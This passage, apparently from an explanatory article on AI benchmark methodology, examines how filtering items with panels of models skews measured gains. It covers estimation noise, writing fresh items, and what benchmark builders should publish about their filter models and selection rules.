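The weights are essential, though. If the builder reported the unweighted percentage of the 370 items solved, F would get 19% and N 51%, and the chart would still show a 32-point gain. The weighted estimate is also rather noisy, since each of the 70 solved items moves it by a whole point. It would typically be off by about 2.5 points, half the gain being measured. Keeping 210 solved items instead of 70 would cut the error to about 1.3 points.

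These items take no extra work to write, but someone has to check them. For an exam like Humanity's Last Exam, where the filter kept tens of thousands of attempts from reaching reviewers, checking even a small sample would take a lot of expert time. It would probably still be worth doing, because a few hundred checked items could be reused for every later model.

### Writing fresh items without the filter

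Some builders have no pool to sample from. When people write items until a model fails, as in Adversarial NLI, the discarded attempts are mostly half-finished versions of the same item. The builder can instead ask the same writers to write a second set under the same instructions, without showing them any model's answers.

Fresh items also protect against contamination for as long as they stay private, while a sample from an old pool may not. But they have to be written and checked, and detecting a modest gain takes quite a few of them. With 300 fresh items, the measured difference between F and N would typically be off by about 2.6 points, which is barely precise enough to distinguish a 5-point gain from none. Halving the error would take 1,200 items.

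The procedure also has to stay the same, which it didn't for Schröder's two exams. A builder can set aside a random part of the candidate items before running any model on them, then finish both parts in the same way.

### What builders should publish

Builders often describe how they selected items poorly, even when no model is involved. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks that select items or candidates by fixed rules, such as a minimum number of links to other entries. Five had restrictions that weren't fully documented. When Li applied the published rule for WN18, a dataset of relations between words, the resulting entries overlapped with the released ones by only 15%.

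Li recommends that builders who filter benchmarks with models name the models and their families, state the filtering rule and how it treats ties, and keep each model's result on each item. Ties are easy to overlook because people would describe both MMLU-Pro's rule and BigCodeBench-Hard's as majority rules, but if four of eight models solve a question, MMLU-Pro's rule keeps it and BigCodeBench-Hard's drops it.

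The table combines Li's recommendations with the figures needed to correct a gain. Several recent benchmarks already publish some of this.

| What to publish | Why it helps | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the pool and each filter model's score on it | Limits how large the pool gain can be | Humanity's Last Exam (2025) gives the number of attempts and how many passed; SWE-Bench Pro V2 (2026) gives scores on all its tasks |
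| The filter models and their families | Shows which comparisons involve a filter model or its relatives | Humanity's Last Exam names its panel |
| The exact rule, including ties | Lets others repeat the selection | Humanity's Last Exam, including its exception for multiple-choice questions |
| Each filter model's result on each item | Allows corrections for luck and for a model's own vote | Gupta and colleagues tag the easy items they put back |
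| Fresh runs of the filter models | Removes the bad luck of the filtering run | Humanity's Last Exam |
| Filter models and outside models in separate lists | Stops readers from treating a handicap as a difference in ability | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) warns that comparisons with its two filter models may be unfair |

Results on each item are especially useful. For example, MMLU-Pro would have kept any question that at most three of the seven filter models other than Llama-2-13b solved, whatever Llama-2-13b answered. An evaluator could compare Llama-2-13b with a newer model on only those questions, and Llama-2-13b's own answers would then have no effect on which questions were included, though the answers of related models still would.

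Li found that the panel's votes aren't available for MMLU-Pro, so nobody can do this for that benchmark. Builders who want to keep their questions private could still publish the votes by item number, without the question text.

The method doesn't work when builders filter with a single model, or keep only the items that every model in a panel fails, because every kept item then depended on every model's failure. Those builders need to publish fresh runs and a sample of the solved items instead.

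Li asks anyone comparing models on a filtered benchmark, including companies that announce scores, to say whether one of those models, or a closely related model, was on the panel. Li also asks them to say whether the published score comes from the same answers that were used in the panel's vote. We can be certain that a model's own vote didn't help it only if the score comes from those same answers.
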